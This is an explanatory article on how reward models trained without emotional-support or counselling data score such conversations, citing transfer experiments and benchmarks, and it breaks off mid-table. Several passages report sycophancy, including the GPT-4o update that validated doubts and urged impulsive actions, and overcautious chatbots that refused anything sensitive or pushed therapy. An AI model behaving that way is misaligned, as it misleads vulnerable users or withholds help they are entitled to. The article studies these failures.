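# How reward models score kinds of conversation missing from their training data

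## What does a reward model learn, and how does a kind of conversation go missing from its training?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score for how good the reply is. Chatbot developers depend on them because people couldn't rate every reply a chatbot writes during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use reward models to choose among drafts of an answer and to filter data for later training.

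A reward model learns to score replies from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. Human raters, or a language model standing in for them, create a pair by marking the better of two replies to the same prompt. After training, the reward model will score any reply, including replies to kinds of prompt that were missing from its pairs. A model whose pairs were all about code, recipes and essay drafts still returns a score for a reply to someone whose father has just died. The reliability of such scores matters a good deal in emotional support, personal crises, personal advice and contested beliefs, where a wrong score can train a chatbot to do harm.

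A scalar reward model, the classic design, outputs one number per reply. Some papers call it a "discriminative" reward model or a "sequence classifier". A generative reward model is trained to write out a judgement, often with reasoning, before its verdict. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to pick the better reply, with no reward training. The mathematics below applies to scalar reward models.

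### From a comparison to a score

Most scalar reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the probability that a rater prefers the chosen reply as

P = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score. The loss for the pair, which training tries to make small, is −ln P. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a widely used test of reward models, give the same quantity as ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)). Some values:

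| Chosen score | Rejected score | Difference | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 101.2 | 100.2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

Training lowers the loss by pushing the chosen reply's score up and the rejected reply's score down. The push is proportional to 1 − P, so a pair with P = 0.73 gets a push of 0.27, while a pair already ranked correctly by four points gets about 0.02. Where raters disagree, the pushes balance once the model's probability matches their split. If 73 of 100 raters favour one reply, the two scores settle about one point apart. The difference between two scores therefore estimates how raters would split between the replies.

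The last row of the table is the most relevant to missing conversations. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. More generally, Eisenstein and colleagues note that for any reward function r(x, y) of a prompt x and a reply y, adding any amount C(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves the training objective unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. So a score of 3 for a reply about grief and a score of 1 for a reply about Python give no reason to think the first reply is better. The arbitrary constant is also a problem when combining several reward models, since the median or minimum of their scores means little if each model has its own zero. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a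 small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The loss has no term for a prompt outside the training data, so it leaves the ranking of replies as unconstrained as the level of their scores. Two reward models could agree on every training pair and still rank two replies to a grieving user in opposite orders. Both models can score those replies because each uses the same weights for every prompt, and what it learned from code and essays carries over in some form. A learned preference for replies that address what the user wrote probably carries over well, but a preference for long replies with headings also carries over and may do damage.

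Eisenstein and colleagues show that reward models trained on the same data can score the same replies differently. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, combining five seeds for pretraining with five for reward training. On held-out pairs from a helpfulness dataset, the largest models averaged 69.2% correct, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 replies, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several of the 16 replies may be nearly equal. But near-ties would not explain why models from other pretraining runs scored the winning reply markedly lower than models from the same run did. The prompts in this test were of a familiar kind, and only the replies differed from the training data.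 Models would presumably disagree at least as much on a kind of prompt missing from their training.

### Measuring what carries over

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen reply higher. Guessing gives 50%. Best-of-N accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model ranks the one good reply above all the worse ones, is stricter. If its errors were independent, a model that is right on 85% of pairs would rank the good reply above four worse ones on only about 52% of prompts (0.85⁴).

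In practice, a reward model's errors are rarely independent. Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models in *RMGAP* on 1,097 sets of four replies each. The best model got about 70% of pairs right. If its errors were independent, it would rank the good reply above all three rivals 34% of the time, but it did so 49% of the time. The same good reply appears in all three comparisons, so a model that underrates it tends to get several comparisons wrong at once. Random guessing shows the effect most clearly. Multiplying three coin flips gives 12.5%, but random scores put the good reply first of four 25% of the time, which is the baseline that Malik and colleagues use. Readers comparing figures across papers need to know which measure each paper uses, because 49% is almost double the guessing rate against three rivals but slightly worse than guessing on pairs.

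Neither measure, taken once, isolates the effect of leaving a category out of training. Suppose a reward model trained without any grief conversations scores 80% on coding pairs and 66% on grief pairs. The 14-point difference may only mean that grief pairs are harder to judge and that raters disagree more about them. The useful comparison is with a second model that is trained with grief pairs and tested on the same grief pairs as the first. The transfer gap is accuracy on a category when the model is trained with it minus accuracy when the model is trained without it. If the second model scores 70%, the gap is 4 points.

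The two training sets should be the same size, or the 4-point gap will also include the effect of having less data. The gap is also small for a test set of 500 pairs, where each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. Experiments of roughly this design exist, and *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) supplied counselling data that make some of them possible.

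### What can change around one message

A user might write, "My dad died three weeks ago and my manager keeps asking when I'll be back to normal." A reward model's training could have left it unprepared for this message in several ways, which need different fixes.

A reward model faces a prompt shift when the message itself is of a kind missing from its training prompts, which might all have been about software and homework. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, define prompt shift as a change in the distribution of prompts between training and testing. To isolate it, they trained reward models on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the same labellers judging both.

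The training data may instead include many bereaved users, but with replies from an older chatbot that wrote two stiff sentences and a helpline number, while today's chatbot writes four warm paragraphs. This is a response shift, in which familiar prompts get unfamiliar replies. Lin and colleagues produced one by keeping the prompts of UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, and having a newer model write new replies, which GPT-4 then compared under the dataset's original protocol. A year earlier, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) had varied prompts and replies separately. In tests across datasets, Lin and colleagues found that ordinary reward models lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, and that the implicit reward inside a chatbot trained directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, lost more.

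In the remaining case, called criterion shift, the prompt and replies stay the same but the standard for a good reply differs between training and use. Suppose one reply explains bereavement leave and drafts an email to the manager, and the other acknowledges the loss and asks what the past three weeks have been like. Raters for an office assistant might well choose the draft email, while raters for a counselling service might choose the question. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observe in *RewardAnything* that different rankings of the same replies can each be reasonable under different standards, but an ordinary reward model learns a single implicit standard from its data. Unless the standard is stated, the model's input doesn't indicate which one applies. Zhou and Li state the standard in the prompt. They keep four replies fixed and rewrite the request so that each reply in turn becomes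 the right one. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits one request, and a chatty explanation for teenagers suits another. The modest scores on their benchmark suggest that reward models adjust only partly to a stated standard.

Most experiments don't separate the effects of prompts, reply styles and labelling rules. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others without training on any examples from them. A model trained on HelpSteer3 did well on held-out pairs from that dataset but substantially worse on Anthropic's helpfulness data. All three factors can differ between the two datasets, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. Leaving a category out of training has the same drawback. Removing grief conversations removes the grieving prompts, the consoling replies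 and the raters' judgments about what consoles, and the transfer gap measures only the combined effect.

### How a category drops out

A kind of conversation often goes missing from training data without anyone removing it. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of a common open training mix of about 800,000 samples. UltraFeedback supplies 340,000 of them and a reasoning dataset another 162,000, and the rest covers general helpfulness, Reddit answers, safety and multi-turn chat. No part is devoted to emotional support or crisis. The Reddit and general-chat portions probably include some such messages, so "missing" is usually a matter of degree. *Value Imprint* (2024) audited the values expressed in three RLHF datasets and similarly found that information-seeking dominated, while well-being and tolerance were scarce.

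A developer might also cut a category on purpose, because the reward model would learn the wrong lesson from its ratings. For example, people who describe a quarrel with a friend may prefer the reply that takes their side. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured the preference for validation in three human preference datasets. They defined validation as affirming the user's view or feelings, warranted or not, and calculated the margin between how often the preferred reply was the more validating one and how often it was the less validating one. Overall the margins were small, at 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grading model judged invalid, the margin rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but fell to 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community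 Alignment.

Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users on an open website, while Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Part of the contrast may therefore come from what each group thought it was judging, and the conversations differ too. Still, anyone training on the Arena votes has a reason to distrust that slice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing and reweighting such slices, which loses less information than deleting them. Across Chatbot Arena as a whole, voters preferred the less validating reply in 19.8% of comparisons, and deleting a slice discards its share of those votes along with the votes for flattering replies.

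The best-known case of approval ratings going wrong is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI said the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. An earlier OpenAI note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the case shows a plausible mechanism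 but does not measure its effect. The account does not mention removing any category of conversation in response. It acknowledges that personal advice had not been a primary focus, although many people had come to use ChatGPT for it.

Privacy is another reason to leave a category out. Messages about a divorce or a diagnosis are full of names, employers and medical details, and the easiest way to protect that information is to exclude the messages. A developer can keep the category by masking the details instead. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) describes a dataset of 11,066 support dialogues from Reddit, collected to train a simulator of people seeking help, with personal information masked throughout.

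Safety filters remove conversations more bluntly. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built an empathy reward model for the companion chatbot of the same name, using human-annotated dialogues. They kept scenes that called for empathy and excluded unsafe content. They explain that sexual content can be mistaken for emotional closeness, but they don't say whether the filter also removed messages about self-harm. If it did, the reward model wasn't trained to score empathy in the conversations where a mistake does the most harm.

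Filtering rules that don't target any topic can still remove some kinds of conversation more than others. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a Meta project on learning from real ChatGPT conversations, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) dropped every conversation of more than ten turns "to maintain task focus and coherence". The rule probably removes few ordinary chatbot conversations, as the conversations averaged 2.54 turns. Conversations between people about distress tend to be longer. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026), a survey of language models in mental health, gives averages of 14.1 turns for ESConv, a standard emotional-support dataset, and 23.4 for another, though one large Chinese dataset averages only 5.7. Papers may count turns differently, so these averages are only roughly comparable with the ten-turn limit.

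Jin and colleagues also discarded pairs whose rejected reply had a length below 1,878, reasoning that vague prompts draw short answers. They don't give a unit, but 1,878 characters is roughly 300 words, and 1,878 tokens is far more. In the emotional-support pairs of *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which average 12.42 turns, rejected replies run to 70 words and chosen ones to 76. A short answer is often the right one for a person in distress, so a filter of this kind would remove nearly all of these pairs. Jin and colleagues also excluded users with more than 100 conversations as probable scripts, a rule that would exclude a lonely person who logs on every evening. Their pairs trained the chatbot directly, not through a reward model, but the same filters would remove the same kinds of conversation from reward-model data.

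Even data collected for counselling can lose its most urgent messages in this way. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* describes a rule that discarded client messages shorter than 100 characters or longer than 1,000. That rule would have discarded "I can't do this anymore", which has 23 characters. Of the 26,483 messages that remained, 529 (2%) concerned crisis and safety.

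Outsiders can seldom tell which of these has happened to a commercial model. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Developers mostly explained how they used preference data in training, and said much less about how they chose the prompts and what they filtered out.

A kind of conversation with no preference pairs is still present in the text used to pretrain the underlying language model. Developers build a reward model from a language model pretrained on enormous amounts of web text, which includes many public posts in which people console one another. The Reddit forums used in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, for example, have more than 500,000 members each. The model has therefore learned a good deal about how people write to the bereaved before it is trained on any comparisons.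 It has also picked up biases, which *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces into the finished reward model's scores.

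## What happens when a reward model is trained without a category and then tested on it?

Pretraining already covers a good deal of consoling, so a reward model might judge counselling replies well without any counselling pairs in its training data. Mian Zhang, Shaun Eack and Zhiyu Zoey Chen tested this most directly in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, where they trained reward models of the same size with and without counselling pairs. The model trained without them ranked 85.5% of counselling test pairs correctly, compared with about 96% for the models trained with them. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, but several features of the study make it hard to say how much of it has to do with counselling.

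### The counselling experiment

The dataset, PsyCoPref, starts from 26,483 client messages that remained after filtering public counselling and mental-health collections. The messages average 366 characters and cover 42 topics, from anxiety (3,714 messages) and family conflict (2,358) to grief (1,023) and self-harm (231). For each message, the researchers drew four language models at random from a pool of 20, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o, and asked each to reply as a psychotherapist.

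GPT-4o then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, which the researchers had worked out with experts in social work and psychiatry. Four are desirable in any chatbot talking to a person in difficulty: empathy, relevance to the person's situation, clarity and avoiding harm. The other three come from counselling theory: helping clients explore their own thoughts, supporting their autonomy, and suiting their stage of change. For example, a client who is unsure about giving up drinking needs help thinking it through, and after stopping needs help keeping it up. Each reply's overall score is the average of its seven ratings.

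For training, the researchers kept the 34,329 pairs of replies whose overall scores differed by at least one point. For testing, they set aside 3,291 messages and paired the highest-scoring reply to each with the lowest-scoring one. They again dropped pairs less than a point apart, leaving 2,324 pairs.

The equal-budget experiment compared three reward models, each trained from Meta's open language model Llama 8B on 10,000 pairs. The first was trained only on HelpSteer2, a general-purpose preference dataset, the second only on PsyCoPref, and the third on 5,000 pairs from each. All three were then tested on the counselling pairs and on RewardBench, a general benchmark that covers chat, safety, maths and code.

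| Training data (10,000 pairs) | Accuracy on counselling pairs | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| General only | 85.5% | 88.8% |
| Counselling only | 96.3% | 74.5% |
| Half and half | 95.8% | 89.6% |

The transfer gap for counselling is 10.3 points (95.8 − 85.5) when the general-only model is compared with the half-and-half model, and 10.8 points when it is compared with the counselling-only model. The general-only model gets 14.5% of counselling pairs wrong, more than three times the half-and-half model's 4.2%. Sampling error on the 2,324 test pairs is under a point, so the choice of test pairs can't explain the gap.

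Leaving out general data instead lowers the RewardBench score by 15.1 points compared with the half-and-half model, or 14.3 compared with the general-only model. The counselling-only model's training data lacks almost everything RewardBench tests, a much larger omission than the one kind of conversation missing from the general-only model's. Even so, 10,000 pairs of replies to unhappy people produce a reward model that beats guessing by 24.5 points on a test that includes maths and code, which is perhaps surprising.

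Adding 5,000 counselling pairs to the training data recovers nearly all of the loss, and another 5,000 add only half a point. The experiment didn't include smaller numbers of pairs, so the minimum needed is unknown.

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's probabilities are from its actual success rate. For example, a model that gives its choices 80% and is right 70% of the time has an error of 10 points. On counselling pairs, the general-only model's error is 1.9 points, lower than the half-and-half model's 4.7. The general-only model's extra mistakes must therefore fall mostly on pairs that it scores close together, so a developer could in principle treat a small score difference as a warning. The counselling-only model is much less well calibrated on RewardBench, where its error is 12.7 points.

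### How steady are these numbers?

Zhang, Eack and Chen also trained models on the larger datasets without equalising their sizes. Llama 8B scored 81.7% on counselling after training on HelpSteer2 alone and 97.5% after training on HelpSteer2 plus PsyCoPref, a gap of 15.8 points. A 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 81.6% and 97.6%. These gaps are less informative than the one between models trained on equal amounts of data, because the models with counselling data also had 34,329 more training pairs.

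The larger runs are more useful as a check on the baseline. Two Llama 8B reward models, both trained only on HelpSteer2, scored 85.5% and 81.7% on the same counselling pairs. The difference of almost four points might come from the number of pairs, the length of training or chance, but the paper doesn't explain it and reports only one figure for each setting, so there is no way to tell. A four-point difference is too small to account for a gap of ten, but it makes the smaller effects doubtful. The half-and-half model's lead of 0.8 points on RewardBench could easily be noise. So could the 0.6 points that the 8B model gained from counselling data in the larger runs, where the 3B model gained 2.5.

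The researchers take these gains on RewardBench seriously and offer an explanation for them. In one of their examples, a user asks how to perform an appendectomy at home on a spouse. The general model often prefers replies that comply with such requests, while the model trained with counselling data prefers a kind but firm refusal. It seems plausible that a model would learn this from pairs about vulnerable people, but the researchers support their explanation only with selected examples, and the paper gives no RewardBench scores by category.

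### Reward models that other developers trained

The same counselling pairs separate existing reward models far more sharply. The table also includes four LLM judges.

| Model | Role | Accuracy on counselling pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Reward model | 57.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Reward model | 87.3% |
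| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | LLM judge | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LLM judge | 80.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | LLM judge | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | LLM judge | 88.2% |

A developer would not have predicted the 29-point gap between the smaller Skywork model and Nemotron on counselling from their RewardBench scores, which differ by less than a point. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists these scores as 93.1% for the Skywork model and 93.9% for Nemotron.

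The row for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the relevant comparison for the equal-budget experiment. Without any reward training, this model matches GPT-4o's preference 80.1% of the time. A Llama of the same size with reward training on HelpSteer2 matches it between 81.7% and 85.5% of the time. So most of the general-only reward model's accuracy on counselling was probably there before reward training, and the general preference pairs added a little.

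Other training mixtures seem to lower a model's score. The smaller Skywork model also starts from Llama 3.1 8B, yet it scores 22 points below the prompted version. Its training data included HelpSteer2, since *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) draws 7,221 HelpSteer2 pairs from Skywork's collection of 80,000. The cause is presumably the rest of that collection or the way Skywork trained the model. The model's calibration is also off by 33 points on counselling, so a large difference between its scores means little. These comparisons are uncontrolled because the models differ in size, data and method, but they suggest that "trained on general data" is too loose a description to predict how a reward model will handle a left-out category.

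### Is the gap about counselling or about GPT-4o?

GPT-4o supplied every label in PsyCoPref. A reward model trained on those labels will learn GPT-4o's preferences along with whatever the labels get right about good counselling, and both will raise its test score.

To check the labels, the researchers hired two professional psychotherapists, who each judged 200 of the pairs. The therapists agreed with each other on 174 of them (87%). One matched GPT-4o's label on 184 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. The 8B reward model trained on all of PsyCoPref matches GPT-4o's label on 97.8% of test pairs, a higher rate than either therapist's agreement with GPT-4o or their agreement with each other.

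How much this matters depends on why the therapists disagreed. Suppose first that every pair has a right answer and that the therapists and GPT-4o make occasional, independent mistakes. Then 87% agreement between the therapists implies that each is right about 93% of the time, and their agreement with GPT-4o implies that its labels are right about 95% of the time. A perfect judge of counselling would score about 95% on this test, about nine points above the general-only model's 85.5%. Under these assumptions, nearly all of the transfer gap is real.

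But the therapists may have disagreed because they hold different but defensible standards. In that case, a reward model that exactly reproduced one therapist's judgements would score 92% against GPT-4o's labels, and one that reproduced the other's would score 85%. The general-only model scores 6.5 points below the first figure and slightly above the second, so much of the gap could reflect the particular standard behind GPT-4o's labels. Each agreement figure is uncertain by about two points because the sample has only 200 pairs. Scoring the reward models against the therapists' own labels would help greatly in deciding between the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

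There is some evidence that the counselling-trained reward model learned more than GPT-4o's preferences. The researchers used it to train a Llama 8B chatbot over several rounds. GPT-4o preferred the chatbot's replies to its own on 29.3% of test messages before training and 87.0% afterwards. The figure fell to 77.0% when the chatbot's replies were limited to the length of GPT-4o's, so some of the advantage came from writing more. The therapists then compared 200 pairs of replies and also preferred the trained chatbot overall, though they found it less clear when its length was not limited. The comparison doesn't include a chatbot trained with the general-only reward model, so it can't show how much worse a chatbot does when its reward model has never trained on counselling.

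The test pairs are another reason for caution. The one-point rule removed 967 of the 3,291 test messages, or 29%, because their best and worst replies were too similar. Each remaining pair consists of the best and worst of four replies. During RLHF, a reward model more often ranks several drafts from one chatbot, which may all be decent. Every model in the study would score lower on pairs of such drafts, and the transfer gap might be larger or smaller.

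The test replies also come from the same 20 language models as the training replies. Some of those models usually win and others usually lose, and models from institutions outside the English-speaking world lose more often. A reward model trained on PsyCoPref can therefore gain points by learning the style of the models that usually lose. The general-only model had no opportunity to learn this, and knowing it would not help with a new chatbot. So the 10.3 points combine the effects of a prompt shift, a response shift (unfamiliar models) and a criterion shift (GPT-4o's interpretation of seven principles).

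These figures may not apply to crises, for two reasons. PsyCoPref contains only single messages and single replies, while real counselling involves longer exchanges. The paper also doesn't break down reward-model accuracy by topic, so the 96% for counselling as a whole may not hold for the few hundred messages about self-harm, eating disorders and domestic violence.

### Changing the dataset without changing the subject

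Some of the counselling gap would probably have appeared even if the subject had stayed the same, because a new dataset brings new writers and raters. Le and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much, because they tested across three helpfulness datasets and, separately, across three harmlessness datasets.

They mainly study strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels. With the simplest method, such a model scores 6.37 points lower on an unfamiliar dataset than a model trained on correct labels from that dataset. The weak labels account for 1.15 points of this. The other 5.22 points remain even when every training label is correct, so they are a transfer gap, here for an unfamiliar dataset rather than a left-out category. The figure is an average over 24 cases, covering two 8B models (a Llama and a Qwen), six training datasets, and two unfamiliar test datasets for each training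 dataset. The gap varies a good deal across these cases. For each test dataset, the next table averages the paper's accuracies for models trained on correct labels. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another of its kind | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.0% | 61.8% | 10.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 68.5% | 10.8 |
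| UltraFeedback | 77.4% | 73.0% | 4.4 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.6% | 67.3% | 5.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 88.7% | 94.4% | −5.8 |
| RAIL | 91.5% | 85.1% | 6.4 |

The mean gap is 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. Much of the difference comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Models trained on either of the other harmlessness datasets judge its test pairs better than models trained on its own pairs, in one case by 7.3 points, so adding data from a category doesn't guarantee better scores on it. The paper doesn't explain this result. Perhaps the preference for the safer reply is clearer in the other datasets' training pairs. When PKU-SafeRLHF is excluded as a test set, the overall mean gap rises to 7.4 points.

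Moving from one helpfulness dataset to another loses 8.4 points, so the unfamiliar subject almost certainly explains only part of the 10.3-point gap for counselling. Subtracting one figure from the other would not show how much, because the two studies use different models, tests and amounts of data.

Le and colleagues caution that these gaps reflect several differences between the datasets at once. The four largest gaps, between 11.6 and 13.9 points, are all between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful. Prompts average 565 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred replies average 389 and 56. HelpSteer3 uses graded preferences from several annotators, and Anthropic Helpful uses a simple choice between two replies. The gaps also partly reflect the amount of training data, which ranges from about 8,000 pairs in RAIL to 115,000 in Anthropic Helpful.

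Researchers could design a better test by following *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), which pairs questions from Reddit's AskEngineers forum with questions from AskCulinary. Both sets come from the same collection and share a format, so the subject changes while much else stays the same. For example, researchers could train a reward model on a forum about careers and test it on one about bereavement.

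### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar replies

An older experiment does test unfamiliar prompts separately from unfamiliar replies, though it makes them unfamiliar in a rather artificial way. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, Will LeVine, Benjamin Pikus and colleagues tested a small reward model on pairs of English summaries, where the prompt is the text to summarise. They then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

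| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. When LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, changing the summaries again lowered accuracy more than changing the prompts. Even when the prompts consisted entirely of random words, accuracy fell less than the researchers expected.

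I think this result is less reassuring for left-out categories than it might appear, even though an unfamiliar prompt seems to do little harm.

A reward model that barely uses the prompt loses little accuracy when the prompt changes, but it also can't detect when a reply that suits most people is wrong for a particular person. That weakness may matter little in judging a summary, where fluency and clarity count for a lot. It would matter more in judging a reply to a message about a death, where the right reply depends on what the person wrote.

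When random changes to the summaries were slight, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. With heavy changes, confidence fell too, and the model was well calibrated again. Fluent counselling replies presumably differ only slightly from ordinary chatbot prose, so a reward model is likely to be overconfident when scoring them. The general-only model in the counselling experiment was not overconfident, but the smaller Skywork model apparently was.

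The experiment covers one small model and one task, and it changes the language of the text, not the subject. Machine translation may also have blurred differences between the summaries, which would lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the reward model.

### When the left-out category reverses the standard

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a case in which reward models did worse than guessing on data they had not trained on, whereas the reward models in every experiment described so far did better than guessing.

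The Anthropic team collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the chatbot into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which counted as the worse one. The team trained each reward model on 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one set scored far below 50% on the other.

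Accuracy below 50% means that the models had learned something relevant and applied it backwards. A refusal tends to lose in the helpfulness comparisons and win in the harmlessness ones, so a model trained on either set alone learns a preference that is wrong for the other. The paper shows the exact accuracies only in a graph. The 8B models that Le and colleagues trained reach about 72% on each of these datasets after training on it. Compared with that, a score below 50% implies a transfer gap of more than 22 points.

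Training on both sets largely solved the problem, especially for large models. When the researchers gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, the smallest model (13 million parameters) lost 7.4 points of accuracy on helpfulness and the largest (52 billion) lost 1.5. They suggest that larger models are better at telling the two kinds of request apart and scoring each by its own standard. Adding comparisons of summaries, which are judged by a standard that doesn't conflict with either set, did not reduce large models' accuracy.

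The same paper reports that such a conflict affected many of the chatbots trained earlier in the project. They gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Their harmlessness comparisons showed which replies to avoid, but rarely showed a skilful reply to a difficult message. Emotional support was therefore close to a missing category, and the chatbots handled it with a rule from a neighbouring one.

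How well a reward model scores a left-out category therefore depends mainly on how closely that category's standard matches the standards in the training data. The standards for counselling and general helpfulness seem to agree most of the time, since the general-only model reached 85.5%. But the test compared clearly good replies with clearly bad ones, so that figure could hide a minority of messages for which the general standard favours the worse reply, such as those where advice is unwelcome.

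### Real user feedback

All of these experiments use comparisons that researchers commissioned or assembled. No one appears to have published an experiment that removes one category of conversation from real chatbot users' feedback, retrains the reward model and tests it on that category.

The closest experiment to training without a category is by Peng and colleagues. They trained reward models on about 186,000 replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, using each user's next message as a sign of how good the reply was. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request, which makes a good refusal look like a bad reply. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find about 572 such complaints and corrected the labels. They then retrained their 4-billion-parameter model without these corrections.

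Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on sensitive prompts, where the refusal is the better reply, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer is better. Accuracy on chat, maths and code changed by a point or less. The reward model had evidently shifted towards preferring an answer over a refusal whatever the prompt, because of a step that affected 0.3% of the training data.

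It is unclear whether this counts as leaving out a category. The paper says that the retraining excluded the corresponding data, but it attributes the result to valid refusals keeping their negative labels. If the 572 cases were absent, performance on the whole category depended on a tiny share of the data. If they were present with the wrong labels, the experiment measures the harm done by bad labels rather than the effect of missing data. The refusal score is also sensitive to changes unrelated to refusals. It dropped to 68.3% when the researchers left out a separate step that added about 12,000 examples of implied approval.

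In their analysis of the feedback data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also split their validation margins by how much was at stake for the user. In Chatbot Arena, the margin rises from 7.8 points when stakes are low to 16.3 when they are high. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, it falls from 12.5 to 2.9. Leaving out high-stakes conversations would therefore remove some of the strongest pressure towards agreement from Chatbot Arena but some of the weakest from HH-RLHF. An experiment could easily find that leaving them out helps with one source of feedback and hurts with another.

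## What do the standard benchmarks show, category by category?

A developer choosing a ready-made reward model usually can't retrain it with and without a category of conversation in the training data, so they have to rely mainly on its public benchmark scores. Of the main general benchmarks, only RMB has categories for emotional support, crises and personal advice, and none has a category for contested beliefs.

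### What the benchmarks contain

In 2024, Nathan Lambert and colleagues released *RewardBench*, a collection of preference pairs. In many pairs, the rejected reply has a checkable flaw, such as a bug or a wrong fact. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) counts 2,984 cases in four domains: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Most good reward models now score so highly that the benchmark hardly separates them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page, part of a database of AI test results, marks the benchmark as saturated after tests of 118 models. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) says the benchmark's design favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

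RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts but pairs replies that differ more subtly. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it has 529 prompts on maths, 441 on safety, 228 on code and 129 on chat. Even the chat prompts test factual accuracy, because the rejected replies are GPT-4o's answers with errors inserted.

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that no developer could have trained on. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished messages from real chatbot users. Except in the Ties domain, each prompt has one good reply and three bad ones. The table lists scores in each of the six domains for the best model in the paper and two others.

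| Domain | Prompts | What the good reply does | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash (LLM judge) | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
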